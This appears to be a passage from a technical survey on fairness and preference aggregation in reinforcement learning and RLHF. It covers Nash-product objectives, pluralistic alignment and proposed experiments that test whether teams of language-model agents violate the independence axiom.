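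Developers of an agent that counts past rewards also have to decide how far back it should look, a question Epstein and Segal left open for their own rule. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older allocations less weight. The agent then doesn't need a starting date, but its developers have to choose how quickly those weights decline.

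### Language models and conflicting preferences

Developers usually fit a language model to human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people to compare replies, build a reward model that predicts which reply people will prefer, and train the language model to earn high predicted rewards without departing too far from its original behaviour. When people disagree, the reward model has to combine their preferences. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses Harsanyi's theorem to argue that the reward should be the sum of the users' utilities.

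Standard RLHF doesn't necessarily maximise that sum. Suppose six people prefer reply A to reply B by 2 units of utility each, and four prefer B by 4 units each. B has the larger total. In the usual statistical model, someone who prefers a reply by 2 units chooses it 88 per cent of the time, and someone who prefers it by 4 units chooses it 98 per cent of the time. A therefore wins about 54 per cent of all the comparisons, and the reward model will score A higher. The four people's stronger preferences add little to B's share, because even a 2-unit preference would have led them to choose B 88 per cent of the time.

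*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes the problem in terms of sources of training data. Giving one source slightly more weight may raise or lower total welfare. Under standard RLHF these effects average to zero, but the weights maximize total welfare only if each effect is zero. An RLHF-trained model may therefore have a single reward function, as the weighted-sum view requires, without weighting people as its developers intended.

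Some developers use several reward models, such as one for each principle the language model should follow. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) lists the Nash product as one way to combine them. This method multiplies the rewards for each reply, so training maximises the expected value of that product. The trained model may favour replies that do reasonably well on every principle, but training does not reward it for giving two principles equal chances of being satisfied.

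*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works on representing different preferences and distinguishes three aims. A model can present a range of views that people hold, adopt a particular perspective on request, or match the distribution of answers in a population. Presenting several views in one reply can avoid the conflict with independence, much as giving two agents one item each does, but matching a distribution does not. If half of a population would give one answer and half another, an objective that rewards matching ranks an even mix above either answer alone. This ranking violates the independence axiom for the sake of accurate representation, though it may also give each group an equal chance of being heard.

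"Nash learning from human feedback" seeks a Nash equilibrium, not a Nash bargaining solution. The equilibrium here is a policy that would lose no more than half of its comparisons with any other policy. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that one version of the method won 59.8 per cent of comparisons with an RLHF-trained model on summarising text. If half the people prefer one reply and half prefer another, the two replies and an even mix of them all tie, so the comparisons give no reason to toss a coin rather than always give the same reply.

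### Teams of agents and a test for violations

A team can contain agents that each have several objectives. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) surveys games between such agents and reports that if they score their expected returns, there may be no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the agents choose, at least one could do better by changing its own. An equilibrium is guaranteed if every agent uses the Nash product as its scoring function and all returns are positive, because any mixture of two equally good strategies is then at least as good for the agent as either one.

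The taxi and harvest experiments measured reward and fairness. They cannot show whether an agent violates the independence axiom. A direct test would give an agent the same choice with and without a third possibility, which these experiments did not do.

Suppose two language-model agents have different goals, and a third agent or a vote decides which plan they follow. Plan A is worth 10 points to the first agent and 60 to the second, and plan B is worth 52 and 20. An experimenter then changes the choice so that the agents have a 50% chance of following plan C, worth 100 and 20, and otherwise follow whichever of A or B was chosen. In a separate version, the experimenter replaces plan C with plan D, worth 100 to each agent.

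| Choice | Nash product with A | Nash product with B | Product selects | Plain sum selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 600 | 1,040 | B | B |
| Even chance of C, otherwise A or B | 2,200 | 1,520 | A | B |
| Even chance of D, otherwise A or B | 4,400 | 4,560 | B | B |

A team that uses fixed weights will make the same choice in every row, unless the plans tie. If the team switches to A only when the alternative is C, it is probably compensating the second agent for the first one's good prospects. If it also switches when the alternative is D, a general attitude to risk, like the one in Allais's example, explains the choices better. The experimenter should also give each agent similar lotteries to judge by itself, and repeat the choices with different wording and in a different order, since both can affect language models' answers.

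The team must explicitly choose a lottery in this test, because random output is weak evidence that it prefers one. A language model may vary its answers for reasons unrelated to fairness, such as the entropy term in a logarithmic pool. The experimenter can ask the team to choose between giving a single item directly to either agent and tossing a coin to decide who gets it, with a 2 per cent risk that the toss destroys the item. A team that is merely indifferent between the agents will refuse the toss, while a team that maximises the Nash product will accept it.

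We can train two copies of a reinforcement-learning agent in nearly identical worlds. One copy always chooses between Atlanta and Boston, with the returns that Alice and Bob would get. The other has an 80 per cent chance of going to California and otherwise makes the same choice. If training succeeds, an agent that maximises the product of expected returns will pick Atlanta 37.5 per cent of the time in the first world and every time it chooses in the second. An agent that maximises the expected product will always pick Boston in both worlds.

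After the chance of plan C has failed, the experimenter can let the team of language models choose again between A and B. If the team selected A as its fallback and now gives up points to switch to B, it ends up with fewer points than if it had selected B at the start. If it keeps A, the experimenter can offer A and B to a new team that never had a chance of C. If the new team chooses B, the first team's choice depends on a possibility that no longer exists.
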